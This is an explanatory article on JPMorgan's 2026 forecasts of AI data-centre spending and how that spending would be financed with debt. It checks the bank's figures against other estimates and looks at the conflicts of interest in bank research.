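# JPMorgan's June 2026 analysis of the AI boom: $5.5 trillion of spending, $4.1 trillion of debt

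## What JPMorgan published in June 2026, and who was speaking

JPMorgan Chase is the largest bank in the United States. It lends to companies, arranges their share and bond sales, trades securities, manages money for funds and wealthy families, and employs analysts who write about markets. In June 2026 several of these businesses published views on the boom in spending on artificial intelligence. Technology companies were spending more on data centres (large halls of specialised chips, with the power and cooling to run them) than their own cash could cover, and they were borrowing the difference.

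Three of JPMorgan's June documents matter most. The bank's credit strategists, who study corporate borrowing, forecast that the AI build-out would cost $5.5 trillion through 2030 and that $4.1 trillion of this would be financed with debt. Its research department judged the spending profitable so far. Michael Cembalest, a strategist on the money-management side, found signs of exuberance among investors in AI shares. Headlines credited nearly all of this to "JPMorgan", but the people behind these views serve different customers and look ahead over different periods, so how far a reader can rely on a figure depends a good deal on who produced it.

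### The terms the analysts use

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre companies, usually Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. The list varies, sometimes within one paper. *Semiquincententacles* (Cembalest, 2026) charts the capital spending of the first four and the debts of six, adding Oracle and IBM.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. The company pays up front, but accountants deduct the cost from profit gradually over the asset's expected life. A company that is building heavily can therefore report large profits while its cash balance shrinks.

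For that reason, analysts watch cash as well as profit. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in over a period, before capex. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. Suppose a company's operations bring in $100 billion in a year. If it spends $70 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is $30 billion, which it can save or pay out to shareholders. If it spends $120 billion, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it has to borrow, sell new shares or run down its savings, even if the underlying business is healthy.

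Large companies borrow mostly by selling bonds, which rating agencies grade by the risk of default. A bond rated BBB- or better by S&P or Fitch, or Baa3 or better by Moody's, counts as investment grade, also called high grade. Anything lower is high yield, or "junk". Bankers use the term "leveraged finance" for high-yield bonds and loans to similarly risky borrowers. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or nothing below investment grade, so a company that is downgraded to high yield loses a large share of its potential lenders.

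Investors measure the price of default risk by the credit spread. Stephen Dulake, the bank's co-head of fundamental research, defined it in J.P. Morgan's podcast *2026 mid-year outlook* (2026) as the gap between the yields on a risky asset and a risk-free one. If a ten-year government bond yields 4% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5%, the spread is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. Dulake added that government finances have worsened and that the "risk-free" asset is perhaps slightly less risk-free than it used to be. If so, a narrow spread can reflect weaker government finances as well as safer companies.

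The last term, the loan-to-cost ratio, comes from property lending and means the share of a project's building cost that the developer borrows. A data centre that costs $1 billion and carries an $850 million loan has a ratio of 85%, and the owners have put in the other $150 million. If the project goes wrong, the owners' money absorbs the first losses. Raising the ratio from 85% to 90% would cut the owners' contribution by a third, to $100 million.

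### Three documents in ten days

On 15 June 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, sold $25 billion of high-grade bonds and drew orders of up to $85 billion. The next day Tarek Hamid and colleagues at JPMorgan issued a note titled *AI Capex 2.0: If You Build It, They Will Finance It*. They expected the operators of the largest data centres to spend about $5.5 trillion through 2030, $400 billion more than they had forecast in November, according to *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026), an account of the note on the Chinese financial site 金融界. About $4.1 trillion of that would come from debt, with high-grade bonds as the largest single source.

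Cembalest's paper followed about a week later. It is dated only by month, but some of its charts run to 22 June, which fits publication on the 23rd. Much of it is about other subjects, including the dollar, Taiwan and the rule of law. On AI, Cembalest calculated that since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, 42 companies had produced 65% to 80% of the returns, profits and capital spending of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. He also saw "signs of investor exuberance", including price patterns in chip shares last seen in the dotcom boom.

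*What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026), published in the business magazine *Fortune* on 25 June, described the mid-year outlook from Global Research, the bank's research department. The department considered AI investment durable and increasingly profitable, and expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027. It raised its estimate of AI spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion and attributed the larger need for debt to higher loan-to-cost ratios.

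These totals and the size of the increase match those in Hamid's note. The $5.5 trillion in the outlook and the note is therefore a single estimate, not one that two teams reached independently.

Anyone can download Cembalest's paper and check the charts, or listen to the Global Research podcast, where the heads of several research teams explain their views at length. For the spending and debt totals, though, people who aren't clients of the bank depend on journalists, whose accounts differ. 金融界 describes the $5.5 trillion as spending by operators of very large data centres, while Estrada describes it as total global capital expenditure related to AI, which could include many more companies. The phrase "profitable–for now" comes from the *Fortune* headline, and the strategists may have worded the qualification differently or left it out.

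Global Research, Asset Management and the Private Bank each published a mid-year outlook for 2026, so "JPMorgan's mid-year outlook" can refer to any of the three.

### The parts of the bank

The investment bank deals with companies that need money. It lends to them, advises them on mergers and share listings, and underwrites their bonds, which means that it buys a new issue and resells it to investors for a fee. Global Research sits in the same division but writes for the investors on the other side of those sales: pension funds, insurers, hedge funds. Hamid's team belongs here, as do Dulake and the equity strategist Mislav Matejka. (Cembalest's footnote files Hamid's note under "Equity Research", though its subject is debt.)

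The trading desk also serves institutional investors. Its market intelligence team, led by Andrew Tyler, sends them short notes on where prices may go over the coming days and weeks. *2026最准”的摩根大通交易台“再变* (赵, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, distinguishes this team from the bank's traditional research department.

Asset & Wealth Management is a separate division, which invests clients' money. Its Asset Management business runs funds, and its Private Bank serves wealthy families. The Private Bank oversaw more than $3.5 trillion of client assets at the end of March, according to a J.P. Morgan Private Bank press release (2026). Cembalest is chairman of market and investment strategy for the whole division.

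J.P. Morgan's *Promise and Pressure* (2026), the Private Bank's outlook, opens with a warning that its views may differ from those of other J.P. Morgan affiliates and employees. In the same notice, the bank asks readers not to mistake the outlook for the work of its research analysts.

On Monday 8 June, for example, after a slump in US shares had ended nine weeks of gains, Tyler cut his near-term view from "bullish" to "tactically cautious". He did so because investors might keep selling the technology shares that had risen most in the rally, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Kim (2026) in the *Korea Herald*. A day later Jack Caffrey, a portfolio manager at Asset Management, said on Bloomberg that shares had further to rise. He expected company profits to grow by 22% or more in 2026, as Ferro and Fu (2026) report in *JPMorgan Sees Stocks Powering Through Any Short, Sharp Pullbacks*.

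By about 15 June the desk was bullish again. Miller (2026), in *JPMorgan Shifts to Bullish Stance on US Stocks Amid Geopolitical Changes*, connects the change with a ceasefire agreement between the United States, Israel and Iran. Around the start of September the desk went back to "tactically cautious". 赵 lists six reasons, starting with the chance of a rise in US interest rates that month, which bond prices then implied was about 58%. The desk was looking two to three weeks ahead, so its caution in June, which lasted about a week, had almost no bearing on whether a data centre will earn back its cost by 2030 and does not contradict Hamid's forecast.

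Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, has called the mood in markets "exuberant." That description is closer to Cembalest's view than to the research department's, but it doesn't commit any analyst to a number.

Some of the disagreement is real, and it exists within divisions as well as between them. The Private Bank's outlook, released on 11 May, argued that stock-market investors were punishing the companies that build data centres because they doubted the spending would pay off. Its strategists thought many chip shares were priced as if the investment cycle had already peaked, and wrote that the AI "supercycle" might be only beginning. Six weeks later Cembalest, in the same division, was comparing the rally in chip shares with the dotcom years. Prices had risen a long way in between, which explains part of the difference. On 15 June a third team in the division made a narrower point.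 J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *The AI investment boom is reshaping stock market winners* (2026) argues that the spending is very good for the companies receiving it today, whatever the hyperscalers eventually earn on it.

The three main documents contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Hamid asked whether the builders could raise the money. The research department asked whether the builders' businesses were earning enough to support the spending, and Cembalest asked whether investors had become careless about what they paid for shares. All three could be right, because lenders can keep financing profitable companies while investors overpay for their suppliers' shares.

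### What the bank stands to gain

JPMorgan earns money from the boom its analysts describe. It lends to the builders, underwrites their bonds and advises them, and it has arranged data-centre loans. Underwriters of high-grade bonds typically receive a fraction of one percent of the sum raised. Hamid's team counted more than $300 billion of bond sales related to AI and data centres since November 2025. At an illustrative fee of half a percent, the banks that handled those sales would have earned a total of $1.5 billion. The $2.1 trillion of high-grade bonds the team expected over five years would bring in about $10.5 billion. JPMorgan is regularly among the largest underwriters of such bonds and could expect a good share of those fees.

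The rules that separate research from banking date from the last technology boom. After the crash of 2000, investigators in New York found e-mails in which analysts privately derided shares they recommended in public. In 2003 ten large firms, including JPMorgan, agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the resulting cases. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, now has separate rules for research on shares (Rule 2241) and debt (Rule 2242). Both bar investment bankers from approving reports before publication or deciding what analysts earn. They also bar analysts from helping to pitch for deals and require reports to disclose the firm's interests. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission regulation requires analysts to certify that a report expresses their own views.

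The protections are weaker for debt research. A bank that sends it only to large institutions may skip some of the safeguards if it says so in a notice on the report. Both FINRA rules also exclude general commentary on market conditions from their definition of a research report, so they apply mainly to opinions about a particular company or security. Commentary from an asset manager, such as Cembalest's, is another kind of publication. His division has its own interest because it charges fees on the money that clients keep invested.

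Economists have tested whether analysts at underwriting banks tend towards optimism, mostly by studying shares. *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols, 1998) compared analysts at banks that had sold a company's shares with analysts at other firms. The underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth, but their forecasts of near-term earnings were not generally higher. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, 1999) found that, among newly listed companies, shares recommended by the underwriter's own analysts went on to do worse than shares recommended by outsiders.

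Both studies predate the reforms. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Ohad Kadan and colleagues, 2009) found that afterwards, analysts whose banks had ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to issue a favourable recommendation, but they were still reluctant to issue an unfavourable one.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to June 2026. A forecast of an industry's total spending differs from a recommendation to buy one company's shares, and it is unclear which way a biased forecaster would push it. A high forecast of borrowing suggests years of business for underwriters, but it also implies a large supply of new bonds, which tends to lower the price of the bonds investors already own. The most useful guide seems to be Lin and McNichols's finding that the optimism appeared in long-range forecasts, which nobody could check for years. The 2030 total is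 such a forecast, while the estimates for 2026 and 2027 can be checked against company accounts much sooner.

In the bank's defense, its own strategists published warnings. Cembalest called the dates by which OpenAI and Anthropic expect to bring in more cash than they spend "speculative, uncertain and subject to revision". On the research side, Matejka said on the podcast that the share of stocks beating the global benchmarks over three months had fallen to a record low, though he remained bullish on AI. Dulake thought credit spreads could widen a little. investingLive's *JP Morgan lifts S&P 500 target to 7,800* (2026) reports that the mid-year note with that higher target also warned of a flash crash, a sudden steep fall, in speculative AI shares. In *Rear Window*, a 1 September review of a year of his calls, Cembalest (2026) counted as correct his view that the debt and equity of Oracle,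 a large borrower, were overpriced.

These warnings show that JPMorgan's staff did not all give the same message. They are weaker evidence that the $4.1 trillion debt forecast was independent of the bank's interests, because most of them were about share prices and the bluntest came from the division that does not underwrite bonds. The bank's researchers were broadly confident that lenders would supply the money, which is the part of the forecast most closely tied to the bank's own fees.

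## The $5.5 trillion: what the spending estimate counts

The $4.1 trillion of borrowing is a share of the $5.5 trillion total, so if the total is too high, the debt forecast probably is too. Forecasters usually reach a total like this by multiplying the data-centre capacity they expect companies to build by the estimated cost per unit of capacity.

### Gigawatts multiplied by dollars

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, because power limits how many chips a site can run. The usual unit is the gigawatt, which is a billion watts, or roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. When Hamid's team first published its estimate in November 2025, its base case was that companies would build 122 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2030 at a cost of $5.1 trillion, or $41.8 billion per gigawatt.

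In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), an economist at Columbia Business School, reached almost the same price by adding up the cost of the parts. The estimate starts with a campus that draws 200 megawatts, a fifth of a gigawatt. Cooling and other overheads leave about 167 megawatts for computing, enough for some 1,170 of Nvidia's current AI racks, cabinet-sized systems that draw about 142 kilowatts each. At $4 million apiece, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and the rest of the computing equipment raises that to $5.6 billion. The building adds $2.2 billion and the power infrastructure $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. A full gigawatt therefore costs $41 billion: $28 billion for computing equipment, $11 billion for the building and $2 billion for power infrastructure.

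The agreement between the two calculations makes JPMorgan's unit cost look reasonable, though both presumably rely on Nvidia's prices. This agreement is not evidence that companies will build 122 gigawatts.

Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt are further apart. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts it at $60 billion to $80 billion, while analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, use $36 billion. JPMorgan's 122 gigawatts would cost $4.4 trillion at Bernstein's figure and between $7.3 trillion and $9.8 trillion at Huang's. Nvidia sells the most expensive component, and a high figure gives investors reason to expect a lot of revenue for the company from each new gigawatt.

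Some of the spread comes from definitions. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $49 billion per gigawatt that reaches the computers. Some quoted prices also seem to leave out the chips. Estrada relays an example from JPMorgan's June outlook in which a company invests $15 million per megawatt. That equals $15 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $13 billion for the building and power alone.

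w.media's *Global DC capacity to go up by 100 GW* (2026) reports that the property firm JLL expects about 100 gigawatts of new data centre capacity between 2026 and 2030, at a cost of $3 trillion. That works out to $30 billion per gigawatt, which is low, probably because JLL counts all data centres. It expects AI to make up only half of their work by 2030, and ordinary servers cost much less than AI racks.

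Dividing total spending by new capacity has another weakness. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while buildings last for decades, so companies will spend part of the money on new chips for existing data centres, which adds no gigawatts. If JPMorgan's totals include these replacements, a new gigawatt costs somewhat less than the division suggests. Hamid expected replacement demand to become a theme towards 2030. According to *The AI trade could shift back in Nvidia's favor. Here's why*, he forecast in the June note that AI chips would grow from about 50% of yearly spending to 60% by 2030, with what he called "data center box capex" making up the rest.

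### From $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion

JPMorgan's earlier forecast came out on 10 November 2025, about seven months before the June analysis, though at least one secondary report dates it to 2023. Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025) appeared the same day. InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025), a longer version of the same story, gives the cost as at least $5 trillion and possibly $7 trillion.

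JPMorgan's strategists attributed the higher number to "at least one consultant", in a passage of the note that Llewellyn-Smith (2025) quotes in *AI to the moon*. They almost certainly meant McKinsey, which had published a $7 trillion estimate that April. That total covered data centres of every kind, and AI accounted for about $5.2 trillion of it. McKinsey's *Data center demands* shows 124 gigawatts of new AI capacity from 2025 to 2030. JPMorgan's estimates for AI alone were close to McKinsey's on both capacity and cost.

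In June the estimate rose by $400 billion, or about 8%. Estrada attributes the increase to higher capacity expansion and a shift in financing, an explanation Fortune (2026) repeated a few days later. Only the expansion can account for much of the rise. More borrowing explains why the debt forecast went up, but a data centre costs about the same whether its owner pays with cash or a loan, apart from the interest and fees that builders often add to a project's cost during construction.

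None of the press accounts of the June note gives a new capacity figure. If the cost per gigawatt had stayed at $41.8 billion, $5.5 trillion would pay for about 132 gigawatts, ten more than the November estimate. If capacity had stayed at 122 gigawatts, the cost would have risen to $45.1 billion per gigawatt.

The truth is probably in between, because components were getting more expensive. In an article on AI infrastructure finance, J.P. Morgan lists rising memory prices among the pressures on builders, along with shortages of chips, electrical gear and skilled labour. On Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown, a 10% rise in the price of computing equipment adds $2.8 billion to the cost of each gigawatt. Over 122 gigawatts, that would add about $340 billion, most of the June increase, even if no more data centres were built than previously planned.

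### Whose spending it is

Hamid's team described the November 2025 estimate as the cost of "global data center and AI infrastructure and related power supplies". That covers assets worldwide, whoever owns them, which supports Estrada's reading of the June total as worldwide spending over 金融界's reading of it as spending by hyperscalers only. The funding plans in both notes also support Estrada's reading, because they include junk-rated borrowing, which many smaller data-centre developers need but Amazon and Microsoft don't.

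The numbers fit the global reading less well. Hamid expected spending on AI chips to rise from $340 billion in 2026 to about $800 billion in 2030. If chips make up half of total spending in 2026 and 60% in 2030, the total rises from about $680 billion to $1.33 trillion. The 2026 total is barely more than other parts of the bank expected the hyperscalers alone to spend, and a worldwide figure should be well above that. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, put 2026 spending at about $670 billion for the biggest American technology companies and almost $1 trillion for data centres worldwide.

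The most likely explanation is that the two counts only partly overlap. Hyperscaler capex includes Amazon's warehouses and the servers that run ordinary cloud services, which an estimate of AI infrastructure should leave out. The AI estimate includes spending by smaller cloud companies, developers and governments. These differences seem to roughly cancel out in JPMorgan's figures for 2026.

If annual spending rose in a straight line from $680 billion to $1.33 trillion, it would total about $5 trillion over five years. To reach $5.5 trillion, spending has to jump in 2027 and then grow slowly, which fits the levelling-off JPMorgan expects from 2028.

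### Forecasts for a single year

Hyperscaler capex for a single year is much easier to check than the $5.5 trillion estimate, because the companies report it every quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five main hyperscalers' capex at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025.

JPMorgan's research department expected spending of $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. The J.P. Morgan article on infrastructure finance gives $697 billion for 2026, and others at the bank used about $700 billion. These are forecasts of the same spending, and they probably differ because they were made on different dates and cover different lists of companies.

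All three now look low. On 7 August, *AI’s next act doesn’t have to choose* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026) put the five companies' capex at nearly $791 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The article is from JPMorgan's Private Bank, but its figures are Bloomberg's consensus of analysts' forecasts. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh was using a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026. Spending at that level would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

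Earlier forecasts had also been too low. In its *Outlook 2026*, published in November 2025, JPMorgan expected capital spending by the technology giants to top $500 billion a year by 2026, according to Duprey (2025) in *JPMorgan Says This Is Where You Should Be Investing in AI*. That same month, the Swiss bank UBS forecast worldwide AI capital spending of $571 billion for 2026 in *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*. By June 2026, UBS had raised its forecast by 44% to about $820 billion, investingLive reports.

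UBS had also given a sensible reason to expect a slowdown. In February 2026, UBS's *Power and resources theme intact despite peaking AI capex growth concerns* pointed out that the largest hyperscalers' plans would consume nearly all of their operating cash flow. In June, UBS still expected spending growth to slow from 68% in 2026 to 21% in 2027, but on a much higher base. Running out of spare cash did not limit the hyperscalers' spending in 2026, because they could borrow.

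The newest rival forecasts date from November 2026. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscaler capex to grow by 50% in 2027 to $1.2 trillion, which implies about $800 billion in 2026. The London research firm Entext expected growth of about 25%. *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (东方财富网, 2026) reports both forecasts, along with a new one from JPMorgan that all AI capex would almost double to $1.4 trillion.

| Forecaster and date | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
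|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan research department, June 2026 | Hyperscalers | $650bn | over $1.1tn |
| Bloomberg consensus, August 2026 | Five hyperscalers | $791bn | over $1tn |
| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | Hyperscalers | about $800bn (implied) | $1.2tn |
| UBS, June 2026 | AI capex | $820bn | $990bn |
| JPMorgan credit strategists, November 2026 | AI capex | just over $700bn (implied) | $1.4tn |

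JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have similar forecasts for hyperscaler spending in 2027. Applying Entext's growth rate to Goldman's base gives about $1 trillion. JPMorgan's forecast for total AI capex is about 40% higher than UBS's, but UBS made its forecast five months earlier and warned then that it might be too low.

Goldman's $1.2 trillion forecast and JPMorgan's higher figure don't measure the same thing. 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026) presents Goldman's number as a forecast for AI capex in general, which makes JPMorgan look $200 billion more optimistic.

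In the 2026 column, JPMorgan's implied figure for all AI capex is lower than Goldman's for the hyperscalers alone. JPMorgan may exclude more of what the hyperscalers spend, or it may still have been using a low estimate for 2026. If that estimate was too low, part of the "almost double" for 2027 comes from the bank catching up with spending that had already happened.

### The November 2026 revision

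The $1.4 trillion came from a new five-year forecast by Hamid and a colleague, Nathaniel Rosenbaum, which the press reported on 26 November 2026. They expected companies to build 151 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion. (The match with the consultant's $7 trillion in the note of a year before is a coincidence.)

| JPMorgan estimate | Years | New capacity | Total | Cost per gigawatt |
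|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2026–2030 | 122 GW | $5.1tn | $41.8bn |
| June 2026 | through 2030 | 122–132 GW (inferred) | $5.5tn | $41.8–45.1bn (inferred) |
| November 2026 | 2027–2031 | 151 GW | $7.0tn | $46.4bn |

The spending estimate rose 27% in five months, from $5.5 trillion to $7 trillion, but nearly half of the increase probably comes from a change in the years covered. The new period drops 2026, for which JPMorgan estimated spending of roughly $700 billion, and adds 2031. The new forecast averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its figure for 2027, so spending in 2031 should also be near $1.4 trillion. Replacing 2026 with 2031 would then account for about $700 billion of the $1.5 trillion increase.

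The remaining $800 billion comes from higher projected spending in 2027 to 2030, the four years that both forecasts cover. The total for those years rises from about $4.8 trillion to $5.6 trillion, or by roughly 17%. These estimates assume that the June total counted all of 2026. If the June path's $1.33 trillion were used for the added year, the change in years covered would account for a smaller share of the increase, a little over 40%.

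Between the two November forecasts, capacity rose by 24% and the cost per gigawatt by 11%. Of the $1.9 trillion difference in spending, about $1.2 trillion would pay for the additional 29 gigawatts at the old cost per gigawatt, and $0.7 trillion reflects the higher cost. That higher cost could come from more expensive components or from a later forecast period that includes more replacement chips.

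The strategists also expected financing needs for AI processors to reach as much as four times those for power by 2031. In Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, computing equipment costs fourteen times as much as power infrastructure. JPMorgan's power category therefore seems to include much more than substations and grid connections, perhaps new power plants.

Van Nieuwerburgh's own projection is higher still, at $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States alone between 2025 and 2032. That averages almost $1.3 trillion a year, against JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion for the world. He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts in the country by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts afterwards. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 account for $7.5 trillion, and the rest of the investment is early spending on projects that open after 2032. As a share of the economy, the build-out would be larger than the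 American railway, electrification or highway booms. His projection suggests that JPMorgan's total is not extreme, though his depends even more heavily on developers carrying out their plans.

### Power, permits and chip prices

In the November 2025 note, Hamid's team wrote that only physical constraints on computing resources, real estate and energy would limit demand for data centres. On that view, the forecast depends mainly on how fast companies can build.

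The original forecast of 122 gigawatts required adding an average of 24 gigawatts a year, and the latest forecast requires 30. McKinsey expected yearly additions of AI capacity to grow from 13 gigawatts in 2025 to 31 in 2030, so JPMorgan now assumes an average year close to what McKinsey expected for 2030.

Electricity use is another measure of data-centre growth. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects data centres worldwide to consume 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 118 more than in 2025. That increase averages 13.5 gigawatts over the year. If the new data centres run at 70% to 80% of capacity, it corresponds to about 17 to 19 gigawatts of new capacity. Construction would have to speed up by more than half from that pace to reach JPMorgan's latest average.

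Chatterjee, an equity analyst at JPMorgan, was less worried about this in *Cloud DC Capex Tide Continues to Rise in 2026/27 with 63%/40% Growth* (2026). He expected North America to add 14 gigawatts in 2026 and 16 in 2027, which he thought would easily support his spending forecast. Developers there had plans for more than 140 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and he expected that to exceed 200 by the end of 2026.

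However, David Linthicum, formerly chief cloud strategy officer at Deloitte, told CNBC in June that companies seemed likely to build about half of the capacity they had planned. Half of the 200 gigawatts planned in North America would still cover most of the 122 that JPMorgan first forecast for the whole world, so the bank had in effect already assumed that many projects would fail or be delayed. It has since raised its forecast to 151 gigawatts, which leaves less room for failures and delays.

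Connecting to the grid is usually the slowest step. Matt Landek of JLL cites four-year delays in DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*. A developer who joins a four-year queue in 2027 gets power in 2031, too late for the June forecast. Capacity through 2030 therefore depends largely on projects already in the queue and on companies that generate their own electricity. Cembalest also listed constraints on American power generation as one of four medium-term risks in his 2026 outlook for J.P. Morgan Asset Management.

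Delay also lowers the owners' returns. In the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) financial model of data centres, the time it takes to get power affects returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Companies therefore have a strong reason to pay extra for speed, for instance by installing gas turbines on site, which would raise the cost of each gigawatt.

The total excludes spending on projects that is delayed past the end of the forecast. Chips make up most of the cost and lose value quickly, so a sensible owner doesn't install them until the site has power. If 20 of the 122 gigawatts slipped beyond 2030, the total could fall by as much as $840 billion, although the companies would still spend most of that later.

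Local opposition has a similar effect. J.P. Morgan's bankers tell developers to expect public hearings and negotiations over zoning, building permits and water rights, and some American counties have temporarily stopped approving data centres. A moratorium in one county mostly causes the developer to build elsewhere, with a delay of some months. Statewide moratoria, especially in states with spare power, would threaten the capacity forecast more seriously.

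Chip prices could move the total in either direction. Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips, partly to avoid paying its profit margin. JPMorgan expected 8 million Google chips in 2027, compared with 9.9 million from Nvidia. If competition cut the price of computing equipment by a quarter, a gigawatt would cost $34 billion on Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown. At that price, 122 gigawatts would cost about $850 billion less than at his current price.

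If chips became cheaper, companies short of money would use the savings to build more, and total spending would hardly change. But a company waiting for a grid connection couldn't use extra chips, so it would spend less. Power is the tighter limit for now, so cheaper chips would probably reduce the total even if every planned data centre opened on time.

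## The $4.1 trillion: how much is borrowed, and from whom

Hamid's team expected the $5.5 trillion to come from six sources. 金融界 lists the amounts without sorting them into debt and equity, so the right-hand column below is a reconstruction. "Equity" here means owners' money, whether earned by the business or raised by selling new shares.

| Source of money | Amount | Group (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
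| High-grade bonds | $2.1tn | Debt |
| Leveraged finance | $350bn | Debt |
| Securitised products | $300bn | Debt |
| Alternative capital | $1.4tn | Debt |
| Companies' internal cash flow | $1tn | Equity |
| New equity | $400bn | Equity |

The four debt lines add up to $4.15 trillion and all six lines to $5.55 trillion, each $50 billion more than JPMorgan's total. Rounding probably explains the difference. The strategists described alternative capital as the amount still needed after the other sources. Subtracting the other five lines from $5.5 trillion leaves $1.35 trillion, which rounds to $1.4 trillion. Using $1.35 trillion brings debt to exactly $4.1 trillion and the total to $5.5 trillion.

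The grouping in the table is the only one that makes sense, because a company doesn't borrow its own cash flow. The totals alone don't prove it, since the two equity lines add up to $1.4 trillion, the same as alternative capital, and swapping them would leave both totals unchanged. Under the table's grouping, high-grade bonds supply about 51% of the debt, alternative capital 33%, leveraged finance 9% and securitised products 7%.

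### What the public markets would supply

Spread over five years, $2.1 trillion of high-grade bonds is $420 billion a year, a very large amount by recent standards. In *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?*, Jackson and Liu (2026) of J.P. Morgan Asset Management count $17 billion of bonds sold by the five main hyperscalers in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. They also expect high-grade markets to finance about $2 trillion of a roughly $5 trillion build-out, though they may have rounded the credit strategists' forecast.

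The lenders in this market are mostly insurers, pension funds and bond funds. Some want to make very long loans because they owe pensions decades from now. In February 2026 Alphabet sold a £1 billion 100-year bond, mainly to pension funds and insurers.

JPMorgan's forecasts for 2026 rose during the year. In June, its research department expected the hyperscalers to sell $150 billion of bonds in the United States and the equivalent of $100 billion abroad, according to Estrada. 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) reports that by August the bank's credit strategists expected $317 billion, of which about $85 billion was for particular data-centre projects and the rest was general company borrowing. In November the bank put high-grade borrowing for AI at $368 billion for 2026 and $450 billion for 2027, according to 中财网. The three forecasts may not cover quite the same bonds.

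If the November figures are right, the first two years will bring in $818 billion. The remaining $1.3 trillion or so works out to about $430 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, slightly less than JPMorgan expects for 2027. The high-grade forecast therefore requires sales to stay near their 2027 level but not to keep growing. (Whether investors will go on buying at that pace is a separate question.)

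The leveraged-finance forecast of $350 billion starts from a smaller base. *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026), by the Indian news agency ANI, reports that JPMorgan counted more than $576 billion of AI and data-centre bonds from 31 issuers outstanding in August, but only $5 billion of leveraged loans. The existing leveraged-finance market is larger than $5 billion because it also includes high-yield bonds. JPMorgan expects $65 billion from leveraged finance in 2027, close to the $70 billion a year that the June forecast implies.

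Securitised products look less likely to reach their forecast total. These bonds are repaid from a pool of assets, such as the rents from several data centres. JPMorgan's June forecast of $300 billion requires an average of $60 billion a year, but its November forecast for 2027 was only $25 billion to $35 billion. At $30 billion a year, these bonds would raise half the June forecast, and builders would have to find the other $150 billion elsewhere.

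Some financings are hard to assign to one line of the table. According to J.P. Morgan, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, raised $5.25 billion in April 2026, including $3.5 billion in convertible notes. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so they start as debt but may become equity.

Refinancing is a bigger problem for the arithmetic because it can cause the same debt to be counted twice. Jackson and Liu expect many projects to begin with bank construction loans or high-yield debt, then replace it with high-grade bonds once they are earning money. If a developer borrows $1 billion from a bank to build a data centre and repays the bank two years later by selling a $1 billion bond, it has raised $2 billion but spent only $1 billion on construction. If $200 billion of the $2.1 trillion in high-grade bonds merely repaid earlier loans, only $1.9 trillion would be new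 money, and the builders would need another $200 billion from other sources. The problem doesn't arise if JPMorgan counted each loan only once, in the market where it ends up.

### The $1.4 trillion of alternative capital

JPMorgan only loosely identified who would supply about a third of the debt in its forecast. The November 2025 forecast had a gap of the same size, which the strategists thought private credit and governments could help fill, according to InvestmentNews. Private credit means loans that funds and insurers make outside the banks and the public bond markets. In the passage Llewellyn-Smith quotes, the strategists listed private credit, "alternative capital providers" and "even government involvement" as separate sources. In June they used "alternative capital" more broadly, apparently for everything outside the other five lines.

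It may also include bank loans, which the table doesn't list separately. JPMorgan alone arranged $9.6 billion of construction loans for a data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate project. Such loans must be counted somewhere in the table unless bonds replace them before 2030.

The $1.4 trillion is a remainder, so any error in the other lines carries over to it. If the build-out cost 5% ($275 billion) more than expected and the other five sources were unchanged, the need for alternative capital would rise by about 20%. A shortfall in bond sales would also increase it. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much private lenders plan to lend, and it doesn't depend on whether they have the money.

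Some of the $4.1 trillion could turn out to be equity rather than debt. Van Nieuwerburgh distinguishes private-credit funds, which lend, from infrastructure funds and private-equity firms, which often buy ownership stakes. JPMorgan's total adds up only if all the alternative capital is debt. If a fifth of it were equity, borrowing would fall to about $3.8 trillion, or 70% of spending.

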